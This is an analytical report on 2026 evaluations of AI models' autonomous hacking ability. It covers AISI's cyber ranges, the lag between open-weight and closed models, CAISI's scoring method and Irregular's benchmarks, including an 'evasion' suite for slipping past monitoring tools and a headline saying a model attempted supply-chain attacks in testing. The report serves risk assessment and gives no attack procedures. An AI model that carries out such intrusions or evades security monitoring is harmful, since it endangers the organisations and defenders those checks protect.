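### The first full solves

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. The three successful attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the seven failures averaged about 18 steps each, slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

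The model could not complete Cooling Tower. AISI cautioned that this does not necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the sections of the range that simulate ordinary IT.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI pointed out that a model's abilities can improve notably without a new model release.

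GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish "The Last Ones". When AISI first published the result, The Decoder reported two successes in ten attempts. AISI's post in May gives three in ten without explaining the difference, though one success hardly matters in such a small sample.

The table lists the published results for closed-weight models on all three ranges. AISI has also tested open-weight models on "The Last Ones".

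| Model | Range | Full solves | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | Cooling Tower | None | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (at first 2 of 10) | April and May 2026 |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
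| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | December 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | December 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

The rise from three to six successes between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints is weak evidence of improvement. If the checkpoints were equally good, their nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least this unevenly by chance more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence, since the first checkpoint never finished that range.

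Full solves can also appear suddenly when the underlying skill improves only gradually, because a model must get past every step to finish. If a model has the same chance *q* of eventually getting past each of the 32 steps, its chance of finishing is *q*³².

| Chance of getting past each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Under this simple model, three full solves in ten attempts correspond to a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and six in ten to about 98.4%. A rise of only about two percentage points per step is therefore enough to double the rate of full solves.

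Real attacks are less regular than this arithmetic assumes. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, so by that measure it should have finished about one attempt in five, but it finished none of its ten. That could be bad luck, since a model with a one-in-five chance of finishing would fail all ten attempts about one time in ten. More likely, the second half of the range has a few especially hard steps, and Mythos Preview was the first model that could sometimes get past them.

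### The Zero Energy test

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. It worked with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the security architecture. The invented company has three separately administered Windows networks, for corporate work, management and research. Its administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive tasks, its machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them, and protective software runs automatically on its computers.

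AISI knew the earlier ranges could be solved because it had built a solution into each one. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a technical report by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes Zero Energy as a network that went through threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack it) and a security design review. The models had to find any weaknesses that remained. In this respect, Zero Energy is closer to Irregular's tests on real phones and databases than to "The Last Ones".

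Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with a standard set of security tools but no login credentials for the company's systems. It had to gain administrator control of the research network and prove this by recovering the administrator's password in the scrambled form that Windows stores. AISI gave the models this objective and no further guidance. It also kept internet access off throughout, though it had previously allowed it as standard in its hacking tests, so the models could not look anything up or download tools.

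GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, failed every time. AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for these three models, all from OpenAI.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence of a high success rate, but not of a perfect one. A model that solved the range 90% of the time would have about a 28% chance of solving it 12 times in a row. For a model that solved it 70% of the time, the chance would be about 1.4%.

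Both Astra models had a 100% success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, at about 40% of the cost. Its median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model. These figures show improvement that the success rates cannot, but they don't measure skill alone, since time also depends on how fast the developer's computers generate text, and cost depends on the price of tokens.

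GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the 2.5 million cap AISI sets when calculating time horizons. Under that cap, the model would presumably have failed on Zero Energy. Running the model cost roughly $11 per hour, which would hardly deter an attacker who had the same model without safeguards.

Press coverage focused on the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) leads with this run, but the median run took almost three times as long. Some reports also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had needed to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. A fair comparison would require human experts to attack Zero Energy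 under the same conditions.

### How the models solved it

AISI was particularly struck that the two Astra models carried out what it calls "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen on its ranges before. The models formed hypotheses about how the network's protected services behaved, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned on different systems. When they lacked a suitable tool, they built one or repaired an existing one. Their work drew on cryptography, operating system internals and the rules computers use to communicate.

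Part of the novelty may come from the range. "The Last Ones" has a planted route, so a model that patiently applies the usual techniques needs to do little research. Mythos Preview might have behaved similarly on Zero Energy, but AISI has not published a test of it there.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the models' ability changed too. Sol never solved the same range, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested only about four months after Sol's release, solved it on every attempt. This is the best like-for-like comparison in the Zero Energy results, but AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Thesis9 also describes Sol as OpenAI's cheaper line, so some of the gap may come from comparing a cheaper kind of model with a more expensive one, rather than from progress between summer and autumn.

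### The setup error

A network configuration mistake gave the models more access than AISI had intended. They were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and reach the protected internal systems from there, but they could contact the internal systems directly. Although they still had no credentials, AISI says they in effect began from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold inside.

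The test therefore can't show whether the models would have broken into Zero Energy from outside. This is a serious gap because much of a company's security is meant to keep intruders out. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test separately how models perform when they start outside the network and when they start with an existing foothold.

The error matters less for the comparison with "The Last Ones" and Cooling Tower, because the model also starts with network access in those ranges. Zero Energy was still harder than either in the two ways that mattered most to AISI, since it had stronger controls and no planted route. Starting with access also wasn't enough by itself to succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same access, since AISI describes a fault in the range and not in particular runs, but it still failed.

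It's harder to say whether the mistake amounts to an accidental planted route. It does in the sense that the designers left an unintended opening and the models used it. But real administrators also make configuration mistakes, and capable attackers look for them. After using the opening, the models still had to defeat the protections inside to take control of the research network. The most cautious reading is that the Astra models can take over a well-secured small network once they can reach its internal systems.

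### No defenders and no safeguards

Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, which the older ranges lacked, but it had no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms. In April, AISI had said it wanted future ranges to include active monitoring and real-time incident response, which Zero Energy only partly provides.

This omission matters a lot for runs with a median length of 15 hours. Experimenting on a network is likely to produce failed logins, crashes and odd traffic, and a watchful team might notice them and cut the attacker off. Signs of monitoring might also lead a model to work more quietly, and perhaps more slowly. AISI tested neither situation, so its results don't show whether the models could avoid detection or stay in a network after defenders noticed them.

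Other simplifications also made the range easier. AISI turned off a set of Windows protections because it did not work well with the way the range simulated its computers. The set includes Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the system. The models were trying to obtain a login secret, but it doesn't follow that Credential Guard would have stopped them. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so a model that succeeded in November may not have found a zero-day. The software's maker might already have fixed any flaw it used.

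Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks, which could make it easier or harder to attack. It has no real users, cloud services or forgotten old systems, so an attacker has less to search through but also fewer careless employees and neglected machines to exploit. Zorz quotes AISI as saying that a network without cloud services "is unusual today". The results may transfer poorly to companies that rely on cloud providers to manage their logins. Those companies could be easier or harder to attack.

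Because the safeguards were disabled, the result applies to someone who has the model without OpenAI's protections, such as an approved security researcher, an insider or a thief, and not to an ordinary subscriber. Disabling them didn't make the network any easier to attack. AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, and OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk security work, according to Thesis9.

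AISI says the results support OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in the company's risk framework.

### Why AISI calls the result a floor

Despite these caveats, AISI says its results should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling", and it expects that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human steering the model could improve on them. Success shows that a model can do the task, but a model that fails may have lacked tokens, a good scaffold or a helpful prompt, as GPT-5.6 Sol perhaps did. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which may be the more common way of using them.

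The perfect scores are another reason, because a range that a model solves in 12 out of 12 runs is too easy to show the limit of its ability. The model might barely manage Zero Energy, or it might be able to attack a far better defended network. The long runs suggest that Zero Energy was not trivial for the Astra models, but AISI would need a harder range to find their limit.

However, AISI has shown this floor only for a small network where the models had internal access and nobody responded to the attack. Defenders could lower the success rate, so the models might do less against a company with a security team. AISI's phrase is right about the models' underlying skill, but it is not a minimum for the damage they could do in practice.

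### A direction but no rate

In April, the best model completed an attack on a weakly defended network with a planted route in 3 of 10 attempts. In November, another model completed an attack on a better defended network without a planted route in all 12 attempts. Models clearly got better at whole network attacks in those seven months, but we can't tell from these two results how fast they improved.

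Calculating a rate of growth from the two tests would require a common unit of difficulty. AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than "The Last Ones", but Thesis9 notes that the institute can't put a precise number on how much harder. The time human experts need could serve as that unit if experts had attacked both ranges. If Zero Energy would take an expert 40 hours, twice the estimate for "The Last Ones", the results would suggest one doubling in seven months. If it would take 320 hours, they would suggest four doublings, or one about every seven weeks. Both the 40 and the 320 hours are invented examples, but nothing AISI has published rules out either.

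The success rates add another problem because 3 in 10 and 12 in 12 are different levels of reliability. Even if the expert time for Zero Energy were known, the perfect scores would give only a lower limit for the Astra models' horizon.

AISI could learn much more by running Mythos Preview on Zero Energy, which would show how a spring model performs on the autumn test. Running the Astra models on "The Last Ones" would be less useful, because they would probably finish it every time. Measuring a trend properly would require several ranges of graded difficulty and models from more than one developer. AISI plans to test other developers' models on Zero Energy.

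Keeping such tests hard enough is becoming a problem. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last "a lot longer", yet the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI also says that it has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign of the acceleration slowing. These revisions are decent evidence that progress has been faster than the institute's experts expected, but they don't show how fast, because the models could have beaten the forecasts by a little or a lot.

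## How far behind are open-weight models, and why do the governments' figures differ?

The models that completed Cooling Tower and Zero Energy are all closed-weight, so their developers still control who can use them. This control offers much less protection once anyone can download an equally capable model. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to fix their systems.

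The two governments' 2026 estimates of the lag may differ because CAISI's covers mathematics, science and software as well as hacking. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, AISI put the lag at four to seven months. When CAISI scored hacking separately for a newer model, GLM-5.2, it matched the model to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as AISI did on its narrow tasks.

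### How CAISI turns many scores into one

The exam-board method that CAISI uses to compare models across different benchmarks is called item response theory (IRT). CAISI's version gives each model *i* a single ability θᵢ and each task *j* a single difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

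CAISI uses a table of which models solved which tasks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, choosing the values that best fit the table. It has to estimate both together because it judges a task's difficulty by the ability of the models that solve or fail it, and vice versa. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time.

Suppose model A solves 50% of one benchmark and model B solves 50% of another. Neither was tested on the other's benchmark, so these scores alone can't show which model is better. But suppose a third model, tested on both, solves 80% of A's benchmark and 20% of B's. Its odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) are 4 on A's benchmark and 1/4 on B's. If all tasks within a benchmark are equally hard, B's benchmark is harder by a factor of 16 in the odds. Because A and B scored the same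 on their own benchmarks, B is the better model by that same factor.

CAISI publishes abilities in points, on a scale like that of chess ratings. If *A* is a model's ability and *D* a task's difficulty, both in points, then:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = 10^((*A* − *D*)/400)

Each 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a task by ten. If the model had a 50% chance of success, its odds rise from 1 to 10, and its chance of success rises to 10/11, or about 91%. The same gain can change the chance of success much less on tasks that were very hard or very easy for the model.

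| Chance of success before | After a gain of 400 points |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% |

CAISI says it chose this version of IRT because it is simple and predicts results well. But this version gives each model only one ability score, which can't show that a model is much better at some kinds of hacking than others. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, Mythos Preview scored 57% on exploit development and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, but GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on hacking-competition problems, with 71% to 66%.

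### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI evaluated several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, two months later. It used two hacking benchmarks: Cybench, the collection of competition problems, and CVE-Bench, which covers publicly documented flaws in web applications. CAISI published these scores, in percent, with the Kimi K2 results:

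| Model | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Open | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 26.7 | 16.7 |

CAISI called Kimi K2 only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. That description fits Cybench, where the two models tied, better than CVE-Bench, where Kimi K2 scored 14 points higher. CAISI didn't convert the results into a lag in months, but Kimi K2, released in November 2025, scored below Opus 4, released that May, on both benchmarks. On this evidence, Kimi K2 lagged in hacking by more than five months.

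CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro was broader, giving equal weight to five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

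If GPT-5 also scores roughly 800 points, the American frontier gained nearly 60 points a month in that period. CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 28 points either way, would then equal only about half a month of progress. Random noise in the scores therefore can't explain why one estimate is eight months and another is four. The choice of tests probably matters much more.

Hacking counted for only a fifth of that result, and CAISI published no separate lag for it. The evaluation reports one hacking benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult competition problems. GPT-5.5 solved 71%, Opus 4.6 solved 46% and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 32%. DeepSeek's score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran the model on only some of the problems and used IRT to estimate its results on the rest.

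The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. This time CAISI fitted a separate scale for hacking, using CTF-Archive, an exploit benchmark and the two older benchmarks from 2025. It judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. Across all domains, GLM-5.2 was closer to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. So by CAISI's measurements, GLM-5.2 lagged two months less in hacking than it did overall.

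CAISI's latest model assessment on NIST's list covers the next version, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, reports that CAISI published the assessment on 17 September and found that GLM-5.3 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested another model from Moonshot AI, Kimi K3, before its weights were public. They could run only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model.

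One of these was ExploitBench, the benchmark of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Testers check for up to 16 achievements along the way, called capability flags. The score is the percentage of available flags the model captures across all 41 flaws. CAISI allows the model up to 300 messages per task.

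UK AISI and CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% and GLM-5.2 at 24%. These scores include partial credit, which makes Kimi K3 seem closer to being dangerous than it was. It got partway through many exploits but did not reach the top step, full code execution, on any of the 41 flaws. The most cyber-capable models reached that step on 20 of the 41 on average. Because Kimi K3 had no successes in 41 attempts, its true success rate on flaws like these is probably below 7%.

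The eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 may also be less reliable than it looks. CAISI's own report earlier that month gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9. The joint assessment reports a score 2.6 points higher and does not explain the difference, so small gaps between models on ExploitBench deserve some caution.

The testers also ran Kimi K3 ten times on the 32-step range "The Last Ones".

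| Model | ExploitBench score | Full code execution | Average step reached on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 |
| Most cyber-capable US models | | 20 of 41 on average | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of the ten attempts. By then, four publicly released closed-weight models had done so, and the two most reliable had succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task.

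The joint assessment doesn't convert Kimi K3's results into a lag in months, and rough estimates differ by measure. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6's 16, which suggests a lag of about five months. Kimi K3's full solve came three months after AISI reported the first one, by Mythos Preview, although Mythos Preview succeeded three times in ten. The lag for full code execution can't be calculated yet because Kimi K3 had not achieved it.

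CAISI placed Kimi K3 on its chart of hacking ability over time, but with a wide margin of error because it had only ExploitBench results for that model. The other models' positions reflect several kinds of hacking. Given how differently Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did on exploits and competition problems, a position based on one benchmark could be much too high or too low.

### AISI's study of the lag

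AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones more directly. It gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro its 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each and the usual token cap, and looked for closed models with similar success rates. The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of the open-weight model that matched it.

At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI got the same matches when it repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, so the low token cap in the first comparison doesn't explain the result.

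The open-weight models looked worse on "The Last Ones". GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long attack. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the frontier when it came out.

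AISI's estimate of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which lagged by more than seven months on the cyber range "The Last Ones". AISI reasonably gives range results less weight because it has only a few ranges, but an attack on a real company is more like "The Last Ones" than a set of separate exercises.

Both open-weight models were cheaper to run than the closed models AISI compared them with:

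| | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range run of 100 million tokens | $46 | $85 | $1.19 | $85 |
| Narrow task that both models in the pair always solved | $6.12 | $15.17 | $0.28 | $12.50 |

AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices and ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

A low price can partly make up for low ability. For the cost of one range run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 71 times. If each run had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 71 runs would be about even. But extra runs don't help if the model can't complete a required step, and DeepSeek's poor result on "The Last Ones" suggests that this is often the case on long attacks.

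CAISI's cost comparison is much less favourable to DeepSeek because CAISI compared it with a cheap American model, GPT-5.4 mini. That model has similar overall ability (749 points) and also solved 32% of the hacking problems in CTF-Archive-Diamond. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. So AISI is right that DeepSeek V4 Pro is far cheaper than Opus 4.5, but its price advantage over small closed models is modest.

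### Where the differences come from

AISI and CAISI have both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so comparing their results for each model shows most of the reasons their figures differ.

| Open-weight model | Tester and tests | Closed model with similar results | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
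| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, "The Last Ones" | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |

The two institutes appear to disagree mostly because they assessed different sets of domains. For GLM-5.2, they used different hacking tasks and statistics, yet both estimated a four-month lag. This is only one model, and the exact match may be partly luck, but nothing here suggests that one government is more optimistic than the other about Chinese models' hacking ability.

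The estimated lag also depends on which hacking tasks are tested. AISI's estimates for GLM-5.2 differ by almost three months between short exercises and a long attack. Developers can also train for public benchmarks or choose the ones that suit their model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was level with American models only two months older, but CAISI found a lag of eight months on benchmarks it had committed to in advance, some of which were not public.

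AISI also compares open models with closed ones, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI counts a model as frontier if it scores higher than every earlier model from the same country. The choice of groups has made little difference so far, because the strongest open-weight models have mostly been Chinese and the strongest closed ones American. But OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, beat all the Chinese models on Cybench in CAISI's 2025 results. If an American company released the best open-weight model, the lag AISI reports would shrink, but the lag CAISI reports would not change.

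Testers can also estimate the lag from the same scores in more than one way. AISI looks for a closed model with similar results. Another method is to fit a trend line through the frontier models' scores and find when it reached the open-weight model's score. CAISI fits such lines through American and Chinese frontier models since o1, and also names the closest American model.

Matching an open-weight model to a closed model with a similar score can give a lag that differs by months from one read off a trend line. Suppose the best closed model scored 800 points in August and the next one scored 1,000 in February. An open-weight model that scores 900 in June beats a ten-month-old model and loses to a four-month-old one, so matching could support any lag from four to ten months. A straight line through the two closed models reaches 900 in November, which gives a lag of seven months. Matching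 works well when an open-weight model scores close to a closed one, as GLM-5.2 did with Opus 4.6. A trend line can handle scores in between, but every new frontier model changes the line, so the lag can change even if nobody retests the open-weight model.

Finally, release dates can be ambiguous. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. A count based on when attackers could run the model without restrictions would therefore start at the end of August. Mythos Preview's date is also ambiguous, because Anthropic announced the model in April but gave access only to selected organisations.

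### Is the gap narrowing or widening?

AISI says the gap has narrowed. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 found lags of six to ten months, compared with four to seven in 2026. On narrow tasks the change looks real, since both 2026 results, four and five months, are below the 2025 range. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 lagged by almost seven months and DeepSeek V4 Pro by longer, so neither is below the 2025 range. AISI has not published the 2025 results for each model, and two models are a small sample for 2026.

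CAISI's hacking results are weak evidence of the same trend. Kimi K2's lag was more than five months in November 2025, and GLM-5.2's was four months in June 2026. The lag CAISI measured across all domains also fell, from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but CAISI changed the tests in between. The 15 benchmarks behind the GLM-5.2 figure include none for abstract reasoning, a domain in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%. Removing a domain in which DeepSeek did poorly could shorten the measured lag even if Chinese developers had made no progress.

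There is less evidence that the gap is widening. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly eight months, which describes a fairly stable gap. A Hacker News user shared the evaluation under a headline claiming that CAISI had said the gap was widening, but CAISI did not write that.

The research group Epoch AI provides better support for a widening gap. It combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability. It first estimated that open-weight models lagged by three months on average, and later estimated four months for the period since January 2026. The gap in index points grew from about seven to eight. These changes are small, and the index covers far more than hacking.

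Both sides can also be right if one measures the gap in months and the other in ability, because each month of lag covers more progress when closed models improve faster. With a lag of eight months, the middle of AISI's old range, and a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best closed models in 2025 could handle tasks about 3.3 times as long as the best open-weight ones could. The middle of the new range is 5.5 months, which would reduce that lead to 2.3 times if the doubling time had stayed the same. But AISI's estimate for the past year, with the same token cap, was 67 to 91 days per doubling. At the middle of that range, a lag of 5.5 months means a lead of 4.3 times. Open-weight models would then be fewer months behind than in 2025 but further behind in ability.

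CAISI's raw scores support a third conclusion, that the gap between open-weight and closed models has not clearly widened or narrowed. On Cybench in 2025, GPT-5's odds of success were about 4.2 times Kimi K2's. On CTF-Archive-Diamond in 2026, GPT-5.5's odds were about 5.2 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's and 3.7 times GLM-5.2's. The comparison is crude because the benchmarks changed and GPT-5 was already three months old when Kimi K2 came out.

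### GLM-5.3 and the April jump

AISI warned that it could not predict from its July result whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 was the first serious test of that. Fasano and colleagues found that, like Mythos Preview, it is strong at building complete exploits by itself. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes the two models as nearly equal at this. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

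If GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview, the lag would be four to five months, about the same as before the jump. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about open-weight rivals, but the Japanese finding makes a large improvement in exploit development quite believable. It provides less evidence about whole network attacks, where open-weight models had been weaker.

Epoch estimates a longer lag for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. How much this conflicts with Anthropic's account depends on the starting date. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release in August is January or February, before Mythos Preview. But in late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described the finding in *The Epoch Brief* as a comparison with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago",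 which would mean March or April. On that reading, GLM-5.3 could be level with Mythos Preview, and Epoch's figure would be longer mainly because two months had passed since the release.

A lag counted from the present grows by a month every month until a better open-weight model appears. One had appeared by December. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) puts the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier in general ability, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The 93-day figure is a poor guide to the lag in hacking. NIST's list has no assessment of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and CAISI's GLM-5.2 results and Epoch's figures conflict on whether open-weight models are closer to the frontier in hacking or in general ability.

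## What do specialist testers outside government find?

In September 2026, Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra and compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol. This was about two months before AISI ran the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Irregular used three of its own test suites. One uses real products, another simulates whole attacks, and the third consists of narrow tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

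FrontierCyber, the suite of real products without planted flaws, came out in late June 2026, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). By September it had 226 challenges. Sol solved 34 of them (15%) and Astra solved 86 (38%).

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes the company's counterpart to AISI's cyber ranges. The designers start from a real incident and draw an "attack tree", a branching map of the attacker's options and the conditions each step depends on. They then build a new simulated organisation around it. Some scenarios include simulated employees the model can try to deceive, or a recorded meeting in which someone mentions login details. Monitoring tools respond to what the attacker does. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn them in training.

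The third suite, Atomic Challenges, has 22 tasks that each test a single skill. They cover attacks on networks, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion, which means getting past security and monitoring tools unnoticed.

| Suite | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 10 |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
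| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 27% | 59% | 3.9 |
| Atomic, network attacks | 94% | 100% | |
| Atomic, vulnerability research | 85% | 100% | |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% | 1.0 |

Astra made its largest gains on real products and long scenarios. Its small gain on network attacks is a poor measure of progress, because Sol had already scored 94% and Astra could add at most six points.

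Evasion is different, since a model at 51% has plenty of room to improve. Astra solved 20 of the 22 atomic tasks at least once. It averaged 100% in the other two areas, so the two it never solved must be evasion tasks. Sol and the older GPT-5.5 had each solved all 22 at least once in July. If the tasks were the same in September, Astra failed at two that weaker models had solved. There is no sign of progress, though the two failures could easily be bad luck given the limited number of attempts.

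### How well did Irregular predict the difficulty?

Irregular's difficulty bands do not seem to work as intended, because neither Sol's nor Astra's success rate falls steadily from Easy to Elite. Sol's rate rises slightly across the first three bands, from 14% to 17%. Astra did much better on Easy challenges than on the rest, but it solved Hard challenges more often than Medium ones.

The reversal between Medium and Hard could be chance. One possible split, 43 Easy, 107 Medium, 69 Hard and 7 Elite challenges, matches all the published totals and percentages. With bands of that size, a gap of nine points or more would occur about one time in five even if Medium and Hard were equally difficult for Astra. So Irregular may not have got the order backwards, but its predictions did not separate the two bands.

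Irregular predicts a challenge's difficulty from factors such as the programming language, how closely other researchers have examined the code, and how many flaws have been found in it over time. For a phone, it starts with the score for comparable software, such as a browser, and multiplies it by factors for the attacker's way in, the goal and the device's settings. Because an overlooked bug in an otherwise well-protected product can make these predictions badly wrong, Irregular adjusts its difficulty scores after the runs.

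Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that neither Astra nor Sol solved an Elite challenge, but there were only seven. If Elite challenges were no harder than Hard ones, Astra would have had about a 3% chance of failing all seven, so they probably are harder for it. Sol would have had about a 27% chance, so its failures are almost no evidence that Elite challenges are harder for it.

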